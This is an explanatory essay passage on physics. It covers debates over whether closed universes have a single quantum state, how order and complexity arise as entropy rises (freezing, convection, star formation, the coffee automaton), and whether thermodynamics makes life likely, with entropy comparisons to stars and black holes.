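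Zhao, who had worked on the 2025 paper, reached a different view that month. *It from Bit* (Zhao, 2026) argues that physicists don't need to change any rules in de Sitter space, a universe whose expansion accelerates, as ours does. In Zhao's account, a closed universe has a single state when described from the outside, while quantum mechanics is the description used by observers inside it, and the two descriptions use different Hilbert spaces. Zhao shows how to get from one to the other in a one-dimensional toy model. The path integral yields classical probabilities, from which one can reconstruct a quantum theory with many states for an observer inside. A footnote lists Zhao's own earlier work among the attempts that confused the two spaces. *The Baby Universe is Fine and the CFT Knows It* (2025) makes a related point about a different kind of closed universe, interpreting "one state" as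 meaning that an external observer cannot tell one closed universe from another.

Zhao presents this as a realisation of Wheeler's slogan "it from bit". But Wheeler's bits were answers that observers obtained by asking questions, whereas Zhao's are statistics that come out of the path integral before any observer enters, so the model recovers "it" from "bit" without observers participating. Zhao also names the approach's weakest point, which is that the path integral may not be well defined in a universe with as many dimensions as ours.

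Geng (2026), in *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers*, replaces the localised observer with a field that extends throughout the universe. In general relativity coordinates are only labels, so saying where and when something happens requires a physical reference, such as a clock or a galaxy. Geng constructs a closed universe whose matter is entangled with an external system that has no gravity. The entanglement produces the field, which can act as rods and clocks at every point, and also gives the graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity, a mass. Quantities defined relative to this field can vary, so the universe has more than one state. However, the model needs something outside the closed universe. That condition holds for the interior of an evaporating black hole, which Geng uses as a guide, but not for a universe that contains everything.

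### What remains undecided

Physicists have not settled whether the paradox is real. Liu (2025), in *Towards a holographic description of closed universes*, describes certain closed universes without adding observers and finds no sign that they have only one state. Liu also disputes the arguments for the single state. The entanglement argument relies on a formula that fails in one of Liu's examples when the amount of entanglement is small. The argument from cross-connections comes from toy models, and nobody knows whether the same sums make sense in a realistic universe. Liu does expect physical quantities to be relational, and suggests that in one of these universes a shell of matter could serve as a natural observer, which would emerge from the theory without having to be added separately.

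*A no-go theorem for large N closed universes* (2025) gives a rigorous proof supporting one family of the arguments that Liu rejects. The theorem applies to universes that physicists describe with an equivalent theory without gravity, in which a number N grows as gravity gets weaker. Liu avoids the theorem by denying one of its assumptions, that certain quantities approach fixed values as N increases. If they keep oscillating, physicists have to average over N, which recovers a closed universe with many states.

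Henry Maxfield told the 4gravitons blog that some of the recent arguments that closed universes have only one state accidentally assume that conclusion, though he thinks it is probably true. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the observer proposal solves the problem, Zhao said, "I cannot say that." McBride describes the status of the observer as "still up in the air" and sees no need for it to emerge from anything more basic. Liu thinks the next step is to find out whether the quantities in the no-go theorem really oscillate, which physicists could investigate in the theory without gravity.

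## How can order appear while entropy rises?

If a universe can exist without an observer, the argument depends on showing that the universe's laws would produce one. Ordered things would then have to form while total entropy rises, as ice does every time water freezes.

Ice has lower entropy than water because molecules in a crystal have fewer possible arrangements. The change in entropy equals the heat that flows divided by the absolute temperature at which it flows. Schrödinger (1944) illustrates this rule with a melting crystal in *What is Life?*. A kilogram of water gives off about 334,000 joules as it freezes at 273 K, so its entropy falls by 334,000/273, or about 1,223 joules per kelvin. If the air in the freezer is at 263 K, it receives the same heat at a lower temperature, and its entropy rises by 334,000/263, or about 1,270 joules per kelvin. Total entropy therefore rises by about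 47 joules per kelvin. In a room at 283 K, the air would gain only about 1,180 joules per kelvin if the water froze. Total entropy would fall, so the water stays liquid.

Like the freezing water, any open system can lower its own entropy by exporting more entropy than it produces. *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics* (2021) explains that the second law restricts only entropy production, which can never be negative.

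### The Earth's entropy budget

The Earth absorbs sunlight emitted at about 5,800 K and radiates heat to space at about 255 K. The second temperature is lower than the ground's because much of the radiation leaves from high in the atmosphere. Over a year or more, the incoming and outgoing energy are almost equal, but the outgoing energy carries far more entropy because it leaves at a much lower temperature.

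Bunn (2009), in *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics*, gives the formula. If P is the power that the Earth absorbs, the net rate at which it exports entropy is

P/T(Earth) − P/T(Sun).

With P = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, the first term is about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ joules per kelvin per second and the second about 0.2 × 10¹⁴. The difference is 4.5 × 10¹⁴. Bunn gets 4 × 10¹⁴ by using 300 K for the Earth and ignoring the solar term. Both figures treat the energy as ordinary heat, but thermal radiation carries a third more entropy, so the true figure is somewhat larger.

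The entropy of radiation is proportional to the number of photons, as Lineweaver and Egan point out in their paper on life and gravity, which reappears in Egan (2009), *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life*. A photon's average energy is proportional to the temperature of its source, so the Earth must emit roughly twenty infrared photons to get rid of the energy of one photon of sunlight.

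The physicist Daniel Styer estimated how much evolution lowers entropy, in response to some creationists' argument that evolution breaks the second law because it produces order. He supposed that each organism is a thousand times "more improbable" than its ancestor of a century earlier. Evolution would then lower entropy by at most about 300 joules per kelvin per second, roughly a trillionth of the entropy that passes through the Earth, according to *Evolution and Earth's Entropy* (2010).

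Bunn agreed with the conclusion but thought the factor of a thousand was far too small. Assembling just the proteins of one *E. coli* bacterium over four billion years would take a factor of about 10²⁵ per century. Bunn therefore looked for a limit that doesn't depend on such a guess. He compared today's Earth with a dead one on which every atom now in a living thing floats in the atmosphere as part of a simple molecule, and he assumed that living matter has no entropy at all. These assumptions grossly exaggerate the entropy difference, but it is still only about 10⁴⁴ k, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Sunlight produces about 3 × 10³⁷ k of entropy every second, so it produces that much in less than a year.

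This removes an objection to evolution, but it doesn't explain how anything evolved. The Moon also turns sunlight into heat, yet it is lifeless. Something has to use the flow of energy to build order, as photosynthesis does in a leaf. For a similar reason, Bunn's calculation leaves out the entropy that would be produced if the Earth's radiation eventually cooled to the temperature of deep space. This would be about a hundred times more entropy, but it would be produced too late and too far away to drive evolution here.

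### Schrödinger on what organisms feed on

Schrödinger argued that an organism needs food to get rid of the entropy it produces. An adult's body contains roughly the same amount of matter and energy from one year to the next, and exchanging one atom of nitrogen for another would achieve nothing. But everything an organism does produces entropy, which brings it closer to equilibrium, and for an organism equilibrium is death. It has to get rid of that entropy to stay alive, which Schrödinger described as feeding on "negative entropy". Animals get negative entropy from the highly ordered compounds in food, and plants get it mostly from sunlight.

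Other physicists disliked the phrase "negative entropy". Schrödinger said in a later note that he would have written about free energy if he had been writing only for them, but he feared that ordinary readers would confuse it with energy. One common definition of free energy is F = U − TS, where U is a system's internal energy, T its temperature and S its entropy. Lineweaver and Egan compare U to money in the bank and TS to the fees for withdrawing it.

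The physicist Francis Simon raised the harder objection that people can't live on charcoal. Charcoal and the oxygen needed to burn it are together very well ordered in the physicist's sense, so an organism that needed only order could eat charcoal. Schrödinger accepted the point and took back a joke about restaurant menus that list calories. He added that giving off body heat is essential because it disposes of entropy. A resting adult in a room at 293 K gives off about 100 watts of heat, which exports about a third of a joule per kelvin of entropy every second.

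A candle flame also takes in free energy and gives off heat, so this account doesn't distinguish life from everything else. Schrödinger didn't think it did, and held that life relied partly on "existing order that is kept up", by which he mainly meant the hereditary material. Feeding on low entropy explains how an organism keeps its order, but not how the first organisms got theirs.

### Convection cells

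The chemist Ilya Prigogine studied how order appears in matter that had none. He used the term dissipative structures for patterns that last only while energy flows through them. Lineweaver and Egan give convection cells, hurricanes and the disks of matter around black holes as examples, and treat living things as a special case. An ice crystal doesn't qualify, because it can last indefinitely in a sealed cold box with no flow of energy.

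The cells in a pan of warm oil are the usual example, but the physics is simpler in a thin layer of fluid between two horizontal plates, with the lower plate warmer than the upper. If a small blob of fluid near the bottom drifts upwards, it is warmer and therefore lighter than the fluid around it, so it tends to keep rising. Viscosity slows it, and it loses its extra heat to its surroundings. If the temperature difference is small, these effects stop the blob. Heat then travels through the layer by conduction, while the fluid as a whole stays still.

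The balance depends on the Rayleigh number,

Ra = gαΔTd³/(νκ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, α measures how much the fluid expands when it warms, ΔT is the temperature difference, d is the depth, ν is the viscosity divided by the density, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads. Between rigid plates, convection starts when Ra reaches about 1,708. For a layer of water 5 millimetres deep at room temperature, this takes a difference of about one degree. In a layer twice as deep, an eighth of a degree is enough.

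Just above the threshold, small disturbances grow instead of dying out. The fluid forms parallel rolls, each about as wide as the layer is deep, and neighbouring rolls turn in opposite directions. The width of the rolls is predictable, but in an ideal, very wide layer tiny accidental disturbances determine which way a given roll turns. With each plate held at a fixed temperature, the rolls carry more heat than conduction alone would, and so produce entropy faster.

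If someone turns off the heat, the temperature difference falls below the threshold. Viscosity turns the remaining motion into heat, and in a layer this thin the pattern disappears within minutes.

The threshold is specific to this arrangement. The hexagons that Henri Bénard saw in 1900 formed in thin layers with an open top, and in 1956 M. J. Block identified surface tension as their cause. It pulls surface liquid from warm spots towards cooler ones, and more warm liquid rises to replace it. Similar patterns can therefore have different causes, and the second law alone is not enough to predict either one.

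### Why gravity makes matter clump

Gas in a box spreads out, but a large enough cloud of gas in space contracts into stars. In *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, Sheldon Goldstein explains that gravitating matter tends to clump because clumped states have larger entropy. An even spread of gravitating matter has very low entropy, though it may look like the most random arrangement. The larger entropy of clumped states is puzzling because the particles in a contracted cloud have fewer possible positions.

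Part of the answer is that a microstate includes the particles' velocities as well as their positions. A contracting cloud releases gravitational energy. If it contracts slowly, with pressure nearly balancing gravity, half of this energy heats the gas and the other half escapes as radiation. Halving the radius doubles the temperature. In a simple gas of N particles, the hotter particles have a wider range of velocities, which adds about 1.04 Nk to the entropy. But the volume shrinks to an eighth, which removes about 2.08 Nk, so the gas ends up with less entropy than before.

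The radiation more than offsets the cloud's loss of entropy. It carries away energy equal to 1.5 NkT, where T is the cloud's original temperature. If the surroundings are no warmer than T, they gain at least 1.5 Nk of entropy when they absorb it, so total entropy rises by at least 0.46 Nk. A star forms much as ice does, by giving off heat to colder surroundings. Wallace (2009), in *Gravity, entropy, and cosmology*, notes more generally that gravitational collapse raises entropy, but usually not the entropy of the collapsing matter. *Gravity, Entropy, and the Second Law* (2026) likewise resolves the apparent conflict by counting all the entropy involved.

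Matter in a rotating cloud must also lose angular momentum, or it will keep orbiting the centre instead of falling in. Lineweaver and Egan describe how friction and turbulence in a disk pass angular momentum outwards, so some matter sinks while other matter escapes.

Black holes are an exception to Wallace's rule of thumb, because the hole itself has enormous entropy. Egan estimates the entropy of the observable universe at about 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ k, most of it in the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies. The estimated maximum for the same region, allowing for its expansion, is around 10¹²³ k.

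Lineweaver and Egan trace the free energy that life needs to gravitational collapse. Collapse made the Sun's core hot and dense enough for fusion. There was still hydrogen to fuse because the early universe expanded and cooled too quickly for nuclear reactions to turn it all into iron. The process also depends on matter having started out very evenly spread, which itself needs explaining.

### The coffee automaton

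These examples show that structure can form as entropy rises. Some physicists suspect that complexity rises and then falls in any closed system that starts simple and moves towards equilibrium. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, tried to measure this in a simulated cup of coffee. A layer of cream on top of coffee is easy to describe, and so is a uniform mixture, but the swirls in between seem to need a longer description.

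The simulated cup is a square grid whose top half starts as cream and bottom half as coffee. In the interacting version, each cell holds one particle, and at every step the computer swaps a cream particle with a neighbouring coffee particle. In the non-interacting version, any number of cream particles can share a cell, and each one moves at random without affecting the others.

To measure entropy, they compressed an image of the whole grid and recorded the size of the file. This works because a random pattern is hard to compress. Complexity, unlike entropy, should be low for random patterns as well as simple ones, so to measure it they blurred the image before compressing it. They replaced each cell with the average of the cells around it and rounded the result to one of three values: mostly coffee, mixed or mostly cream. The file size of the compressed, blurred image is the grid's "apparent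 complexity".

With this measure, complexity rose and fell in both versions, but some of the rise came from the rounding. Where the blurred image changes gradually from cream to coffee, one row of cells lies almost exactly between two rounded values, so tiny fluctuations determine which way each cell is rounded. The compressed file then records a ragged border that the rounding created. Correcting for this largely removed the rise from the non-interacting version, but the rise remained in the interacting one.

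Aaronson and colleagues also proved that the non-interacting version never becomes complex. If the blurring covers large enough squares, the amount of cream in each square almost always stays close to its average, which depends only on the square's height in the cup. Anyone who knows the width of the grid, n, and the number of steps, t, can calculate the blurred image, so describing it takes at most log₂ n + log₂ t bits plus a constant. For a grid a thousand cells wide after a million steps, that is about 30 bits plus the constant.

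They had no proof that the interacting version does become complex. A compressed file shows only that a description of that length exists, and the compression program may have missed a much shorter one.

A few days after the paper appeared, the mathematician Brent Werness found that there was one. In an update to a blog post about the paper, Aaronson wrote that the interacting version stays simple too, which follows from a 2009 result by Thomas Liggett about randomly moving particles that cannot share a cell. The rise in the data was probably left over from the rounding problem. In a later post, *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, Aaronson wrote that a corrected simulation shows no rise, contrary to the 2014 abstract.

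Aaronson still defends the measure and the general idea, but thinks the model was a bad choice. Cream that diffuses without being stirred doesn't form interesting tendrils. Werness proposed another rule, in which whole regions of cream and coffee slide past each other. This rule produces significant complexity in simulations, and has been proven to do so.

The correction matters for the argument about observers because it shows that rising entropy is not enough to produce complex structure, even temporarily. Entropy rises in both of the original automata, but neither becomes complex. Whether complex structure appears also depends on how the particles move.

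Other studies do find a rise and fall, though they measure different things. *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions* (Ruijgrok, 2026) simulates cream diffusing in one dimension, sorts its concentration into 12 shades and counts the blocks of equal shade from top to bottom. The count rises from 2 to 12, then falls to 1. But the 12 blocks are just a smooth gradient from light to dark, and the count could never exceed the number of shades. This result is compatible with Werness's correction, because a gradient that can be calculated from a short formula has low complexity in the earlier sense.

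Bagrov, Iakovlev and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-scale structural complexity of natural patterns*, photographed a drop of green dye as it dissolved in water and compared each photograph with successively coarser versions of itself. By this measure, a pattern is highly complex if it has distinct features at many scales. In all six runs, complexity rose quickly and then fell slowly, with some oscillation. Unlike the particles in the automaton, real water can flow and carry dye with it, which may be why the patterns were richer.

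More than a decade before the coffee paper, Calbet and López-Ruiz, in *Tendency towards Maximum Complexity in a Non-equilibrium Isolated System*, found that a simplified gas approaches a path of maximum complexity on its way to equilibrium. They measured complexity as entropy multiplied by distance from equilibrium. This product is zero in a perfectly ordered state, where entropy is zero, and at equilibrium, where the distance is zero, so part of the rise and fall in complexity comes from the definition.

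### When the energy runs out

Structures that depend on a flow of energy use up the differences that drive it. The Sun has enough hydrogen in its core for about five billion more years, and the smallest stars can last for trillions. Aaronson and colleagues put the end of all complex structure about 10¹⁰⁰ years from now, after the black holes have evaporated and expansion has scattered the remaining particles. Egan calculates that the free energy available in any region that expands with the universe is finite, assuming the energy in its matter stays constant. If so, no arrangement of matter there can export entropy forever.

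The third step of the argument, that rising entropy drives self-organisation, is therefore too strong. The second law permits structure to form where energy flows through suitable matter, and it also ensures that the structure disappears when the flow stops. Such structure doesn't have to include an observer. A star can shine for billions of years with no life near it. A convection cell doesn't even keep a record of its past. If someone turns off the heat, lets the fluid settle and turns the heat back on, the rolls may turn the other way.

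## Does the second law make life likely?

The argument for observers requires that the second law make life likely, not merely possible. In 2013 Jeremy England attracted wide attention with the equations behind dissipative adaptation, which seemed to show that the law does make life likely. He said in 2014 that the existence of life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill", and Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* repeated the remark when the first tests appeared in 2017.

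### From one path to two outcomes

Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider many particles in a container. The container touches a heat bath, a reservoir so large that its temperature stays constant. An outside force that varies over time, such as the electric field of a beam of light, does work on the particles. Any energy they absorb but don't store goes into the bath as heat.

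The derivation starts from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards, so every path that the particles can take has a reverse, like a film running backwards. Crooks's relation is

P(reverse)/P(forward) = e^(−ΔS/k),

where ΔS is the entropy that the bath gains on the forward path. On the reverse path, the particles start where the forward path ended, with their velocities flipped, and the outside force also runs backwards. A path that gives the bath 10 k of entropy is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

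Nobody can follow every atom, so the next step is to extend the relation to macrostates, such as "loose molecules" and "a crystal". The calculation then has to include the difference in entropy between the macrostates and an average over all the paths from one to the other. Rare paths that dissipate very little can dominate this average, so Perunov and colleagues include only typical forward paths and redefine the reversal probability to match.

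The last step compares two outcomes, A and B, that the system might reach from the same starting point in the same time. Perunov and colleagues divide the relation for A by the relation for B. With some simplifying assumptions, this gives

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = ln[Ω(A)/Ω(B)] + ln[R(A)/R(B)] + [D(A) − D(B)] − [F(A) − F(B)].

If the right-hand side is positive, A is likelier than B.

Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit an outcome. As with the coins, an outcome with more arrangements is more likely, all else being equal.

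R is the reversal probability, the chance that the system will get from the outcome back to the starting point in the same time when everything runs backwards. A high energy barrier slows a chemical reaction in both directions, so R measures how accessible the outcome is. This is why an outcome is likelier if it is easier to undo, though that seems odd.

D is the average entropy, in units of k, that the bath gains while the outcome forms. D rises when the system falls to a lower internal energy, or when it absorbs work from the outside force and passes it to the bath as heat. Some arrangements absorb more work than others, just as a child on a swing goes higher only if the pushes match the swing's rhythm.

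F measures how much the dissipation varies from path to path, and a larger F makes an outcome less likely. When the dissipation varies little, F is about half its variance. Energy that only drives the system through repeated cycles raises D and F equally, so it doesn't make any outcome more likely.

Perunov and colleagues illustrate the effect of dissipation with a particle in the middle of three hollows. Equal barriers separate it from the hollows on either side, so at first it is equally likely to hop left or right. They then make the left-hand hollow and its barrier rise and fall together, so that hopping back from the left is always as hard as hopping back from the right. If the barriers are 10 kT high, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, and the left one moves up and down by 5 kT, the particle is about 148 times as likely to hop left as right when the left barrier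 is lowest. Averaged over a whole cycle, the factor is about 27. A hop to the left when the barrier is lowest adds 5 k of entropy to the surrounding heat bath, while a hop to the right adds none.

From this they argue that, among outcomes with equally many arrangements and equal accessibility, the most likely are those whose formation reliably dissipated a lot of energy. The derivation doesn't require self-copying, so a structure could look well adapted to its surroundings without having been copied from another. But replicators fit the theory well. A structure that uses the energy it absorbs to change shape may lose the shape that let it absorb the energy. By copying itself, it can change the system as a whole and still keep its own shape.

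### Why the more dissipative outcome can lose

"Equal accessibility" is a demanding condition. If A and B have equally many arrangements and dissipation doesn't vary between paths, an outcome's probability is its reversal probability multiplied by e^D.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy given to the bath | 27.6 k | 9.2 k |
| Likelier than its own reverse by | 10¹² times | 10⁴ times |
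| Reversal probability | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Probability of the outcome | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ |

A dissipates three times as much as B, but B is 100,000 times more likely because reaching A requires crossing a much higher barrier. To be as likely as B, A would have to release about 39 k of entropy into the bath.

The equation can't predict whether life will arise without the reversal probabilities. Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that these depend on the rate of every possible transition, and that anyone who knew all the rates "may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation". Nobody knows the rates for the steps from simple molecules to a living cell.

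Their conclusion about ordered structures is also the converse of what the argument about observers needs. They argue that if a highly ordered, stable structure has formed far from equilibrium, its formation must have dissipated energy reliably. This makes dissipation necessary for such a structure, but it doesn't show that the structure will form wherever there is energy to dissipate.

In *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015), England added the caveat that a structure that absorbed a lot of energy while forming may not continue to do so. For example, a goblet that resonates with a singer's note absorbs more and more energy, but the most likely result may be a pile of shards that no longer resonates. England therefore rejected the idea that dissipation must always increase. He noted that, close to equilibrium, his account is compatible with an older principle of Prigogine's,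 under which a system settles into the steady state that produces the *least* entropy.

### Simulations and experiments

England's group published two tests in July 2017. In *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks*, Horowitz and England (2017) simulated a mixture of 25 chemicals. They chose the reactions, reaction rates and starting concentrations at random. Outside energy sources could drive some of the reactions, but only rare combinations of concentrations allowed them to do so strongly.

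Many of the mixtures settled near equilibrium, where each reaction runs equally often in both directions. But Quanta Magazine reported that mixtures reached states with extreme driving, in the 99th percentile of all possible outcomes, about four times as often as expected by chance. England stressed that this doesn't mean "you're guaranteed to acquire that structure".

Kachman, Owen and England (2017), in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, simulated particles that moved at random, formed and broke bonds, and were pushed by a force that rose and fell at a fixed frequency. Over time the particles formed structures that resonated at that frequency, and the extra work these structures absorbed helped to stabilise them. But Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, quotes another result from Kachman and colleagues, in which high absorption drove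 an irreversible change and left structures that, like the shattered goblet, absorbed less than before.

Both studies show that a driven system can find unusual arrangements without natural selection, but not that these arrangements lead to life. The physicist Michael Lässig told Quanta Magazine that the chemical simulation was pioneering but used one set of rules in a fairly small system. Sara Walker, who studies the origin of life, called England's thesis "necessary but not sufficient" because it leaves out how living things process information. Jupiter's Great Red Spot, for example, has dissipated energy for at least 300 years without responding to information about its surroundings. The biologist Jeremy Gunawardena argues that the origin of life requires structures whose properties affect how fast they reproduce. Eugene Shakhnovich, England's undergraduate supervisor, dismissed any claims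 about biology as "pure and shameless speculations".

England replied that he was claiming only that the earliest life may have got some of its order "for free" and then improved on it by natural selection. He said he did not claim to know where life came from.

The laboratory evidence concerns self-assembly. Perunov and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which silver nanorods assembled under coloured light and came to resonate at the light's frequency. Inference (2021) reviewed work by Ghaith Makey, Serim Ilday and colleagues on driven self-assembly in materials ranging from quantum dots to human cells. This work shows that such assembly occurs in many materials, but the cells were already alive when the experiment began.

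More recent work suggests the link between dissipation and order is less direct. *Prevalence of multistability and nonstationarity in driven chemical networks* (2023) supports part of England's picture, since driving random reaction networks made complex behaviour more common and raised entropy production. But the simulations in *A Drive towards Thermodynamic Efficiency for Dissipative Structures in Chemical Reaction Networks* (2021) suggest a pressure towards efficiency, which is different from a pressure to maximise dissipation.

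Ganascini, Lopes da Silva and Valente (2025), in *Energetics of self-organization in a dissipative two-site quantum system*, found an exception in a quantum model, though they note that experimenters have confirmed a relation like England's in self-organising biomolecules. In the model, a single photon can move a system from one low-energy state to another through either of two excited states. If the excited states are far apart in energy, the chance of the move is proportional to the work absorbed. If they are closer together, quantum effects link the two routes, and the system can organise itself as well as possible without absorbing the most work. The exception disappears when the photon has a broad enough range of frequencies.

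### Does life work better with more dissipation?

If life were mainly a way of dissipating energy, one might expect living things to work better as they dissipated more. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, tested this idea with models of three biological processes.

Baiesi and Maes used a model of kinesin, a protein that pulls cargo along fibres inside cells in steps of about 8 nanometres. They raised the concentration of its fuel, a molecule called ATP, from 1 to 10 millimolar. Dissipation rose throughout this range, but the motor's efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell.

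They modeled the daily clock found in many organisms with the Brusselator, a simple system of two chemicals whose concentrations rise and fall in turn. They varied how fast some of the reactions ran in both directions. The clock kept time most steadily at an intermediate setting, and its periods were less regular at a setting with more dissipation. Their third model was of sensory adaptation, in which a cell keeps a signal close to a fixed level as its surroundings change. Here too, more dissipation didn't generally improve performance.

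Baiesi and Maes explain these results by separating the ratio of a transition's forward and backward rates from its overall speed. The ratio determines how much entropy the transition produces. But both rates can increase by the same factor, leaving the ratio unchanged, as when an enzyme lowers a barrier. Such changes in speed affect which states a driven system occupies, so dissipation alone can't predict its behaviour. The reversal term in England's equation also allows for this.

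The examples count against the view that evolution steadily increases dissipation. They do not refute the weaker claim of dissipative adaptation, which concerns how structures form rather than how well they work afterwards.

### The maximum entropy production principle

That stronger view has a long history. According to the maximum entropy production principle, a system far from equilibrium settles into whichever of its possible patterns produces the most entropy. The principle grew partly out of work on convection, where Malkus and Veronis proposed that a fluid with several possible motions adopts the one that carries the most heat.

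In *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics*, Sawada, Daigaku and Toma (2025) apply the principle to the whole history of life. They begin with a model of short chains of nucleic acid, such as RNA or DNA. The chains help copy one another and separate the copies, but they also break down. If their initial concentration is above about one and a half times a certain threshold, the chains are copied faster than they break down, so their number grows rapidly and entropy production rises with it.

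Sawada and colleagues extend the principle to organisms. They argue that a multicellular organism dissipates more than the same cells would separately, because it has to maintain a complex structure as well as each cell. In a Brusselator simulation they cite, the pattern with five peaks produced the most entropy and was the most stable under random disturbance. In their account, human beings are the latest stage, and use fire, factories and weapons to produce entropy outside their bodies.

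People use about 20 times as much energy outside their bodies as inside, not about 2,000 times as the paper's figures imply. A person who gives off 120 watts uses about 4 × 10⁹ joules a year, not 4 × 10⁶, and world energy use is closer to 8 × 10¹⁰ joules per person a year than 8 × 10⁹. The corrected ratio still supports the paper's observation that human societies dissipate far more energy than human bodies do.

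In their model of the origin of life, Sawada and colleagues suppose that the hardest part, forming the first dense patch of chains, happened through a random fluctuation, and that growth was automatic after that. We would have to know how often such patches form to say that life was likely. The principle doesn't help with this, because it selects among patterns that are already possible.

The second law doesn't single out life either. Sawada and colleagues note that a nuclear chain reaction is also self-repeating and can dissipate enormous amounts of energy, but carries no information. A forest fire dissipates energy much faster than the forest it destroys.

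Researchers also disagree about where the principle holds. Sawada and colleagues restrict it to systems far from equilibrium, while Baiesi and Maes say that principles of minimum and maximum entropy production generally hold only *close* to equilibrium. Two studies of the Brusselator illustrate the disagreement. The most dissipative pattern was the most stable in one study, but the most dissipative clock was not the steadiest in the other, so success in particular models doesn't establish a general law.

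Dormant organisms make the principle harder to test. Lotus seeds believed to be over 2,000 years old have sprouted and flowered, and tardigrades can survive drying out with hardly any metabolism. Sawada and colleagues reply that these organisms are no longer in conditions far from equilibrium. But they define "far from equilibrium" as the range in which a dissipative structure is stable, so any organism that stops dissipating is outside that range and can't be a counterexample.

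### Are people likelier than stars?

Elbaz draws a bolder conclusion than England from a similar starting point. The human body produces 200,000 times as much entropy per kilogram as the Sun, and Elbaz infers from this that life may be even more probable than the formation of a star.

The figure of 200,000 comes from multiplying two ratios. A 60-kilogram person gives off about 120 watts, or 2 watts per kilogram, which is roughly 10,000 times the Sun's output per kilogram. The body also radiates at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, compared with 0.5 for sunlight, so it emits twenty times as many photons for the same energy, each carrying about 3.6 k of entropy.

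To get from this figure to a probability, Elbaz uses a fluctuation theorem, which has the same form as Crooks's relation:

P(1 → 2)/P(2 → 1) = e^(ΔS/k).

The theorem compares a change from state 1 to state 2 with the change back from 2 to 1. Elbaz introduces it this way, but then infers that systems that produce more entropy are exponentially more likely to form. This doesn't follow, because the theorem doesn't rank different outcomes.

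A sheet of paper in a drawer can burn or slowly turn yellow. Burning a 5-gram sheet releases about 80,000 joules. In a room at 293 K, that heat raises the entropy of the surroundings by about 270 joules per kelvin, or 2 × 10²⁵ k, so burning is overwhelmingly likelier than the smoke and ash reassembling into paper. Yet the paper almost always yellows instead, even though yellowing produces much less entropy, because paper needs a spark or strong heat to catch fire. The large entropy increase makes burning effectively irreversible, but it doesn't make paper in a drawer likely to burn.

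Marsh makes the same point about England's equation and credits it to an anonymous referee. Paths that absorb work are more likely than their own reverses, but they may be less likely than "completely different routes". To compare outcomes validly, we need the reversal probabilities, which Elbaz leaves out.

The theorem uses the total entropy that a particular process produces, so entropy production per kilogram is also the wrong quantity to put into it. If the rate per kilogram determined how likely something is, a burning candle would be more likely than a person. A 100-gram candle gives off about 80 watts, or 800 watts per kilogram, which is four hundred times the rate per kilogram of a human body.

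Elbaz adds that the second law doesn't determine which path matter will take or how long it will take, and presents the account as a confirmation after the fact, not a way of predicting what will form. With those qualifications, the calculation shows that life is compatible with the second law, but it gives no reason to think life is more probable than a star.

### How much entropy would a lifeless Earth produce?

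A defender might drop the comparison with the Sun and say instead that a planet produces more entropy with life than without it. On Earth, the difference is probably small. Most of the planet's entropy production comes from turning sunlight into heat, which rock and seawater do just as well as leaves do. Photosynthesis captures only about a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and nearly all of that energy becomes heat when organisms use their food or decay.

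A lifeless Earth could produce less entropy than ours or more, depending largely on its clouds and ice. Its atmosphere and surface would be different, so it would absorb a different share of sunlight. A planet that absorbs more light produces more entropy, but the increase is less than proportional because a hotter planet radiates less entropy per joule. If the planet radiates like an evenly warm sphere, its entropy production rises roughly as the three-quarter power of the sunlight it absorbs. The Earth now absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it. If it were as reflective as Venus, it would absorb about 24% and produce about 45% as much entropy as it does today. If it were as dark as the Moon, it would absorb about 89% and produce nearly 120% as much.

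Entropy production is a poor guide to the presence of life, as Mercury shows. Mercury is so close to the Sun that it absorbs about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ watts, more than the Earth does. Because it is also hotter, it produces only a little over half as much entropy as the Earth, assuming each patch of its surface radiates heat as fast as it absorbs it. But its mass is only an eighteenth of the Earth's, so it produces about ten times as much entropy per kilogram.

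Life increases dissipation more where a chemical reaction would otherwise hardly run. Some microbes live on hydrogen from rocks, and their enzymes increase local dissipation by lowering the activation barriers that keep reactions slow. The energy these reactions release was available before there were any enzymes, and its availability doesn't explain how the enzymes arose.

### Life and black holes

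Living things produce almost no entropy compared with black holes. A non-spinning black hole has an entropy of about 1.05 × 10⁷⁷ k times the square of its mass in solar masses.

At Elbaz's rate, a 60-kilogram person who lives for 80 years produces about 5 × 10³¹ k of entropy. If a 60-kilogram rock falls into a black hole of three solar masses, it raises the hole's entropy by about 2 × 10⁴⁹ k, so a process without life can produce hundreds of quadrillions of times as much entropy as a person does in a lifetime.

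Even a civilisation that used all the light of the Milky Way would take a very long time to produce as much entropy as a single merger of two black holes. If each hole has three solar masses and isn't spinning, together they have about 1.9 × 10⁷⁸ k of entropy. When they merge, about 5% of their mass escapes as gravitational waves, leaving a hole of 5.7 solar masses. Because this hole spins, its entropy is about 14% lower than that of a non-spinning hole of the same mass, at about 2.9 × 10⁷⁸ k. The merger therefore adds roughly 1.1 × 10⁷⁸ k, ignoring the small entropy of the waves.

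The estimate for the civilisation assumes that the galaxy shines as brightly as 40 billion Suns, about 1.5 × 10³⁷ watts, and that the civilisation captures all of this light and radiates it as heat at 2.7 K, the temperature of deep space. That temperature is generous, because radiating so much power at 2.7 K would take an impossibly large surface. Treating the energy as ordinary heat gives about 4 × 10⁵⁹ k of entropy per second. At that rate, the civilisation would need about 80 billion years to match the merger, roughly six times the age of the universe.

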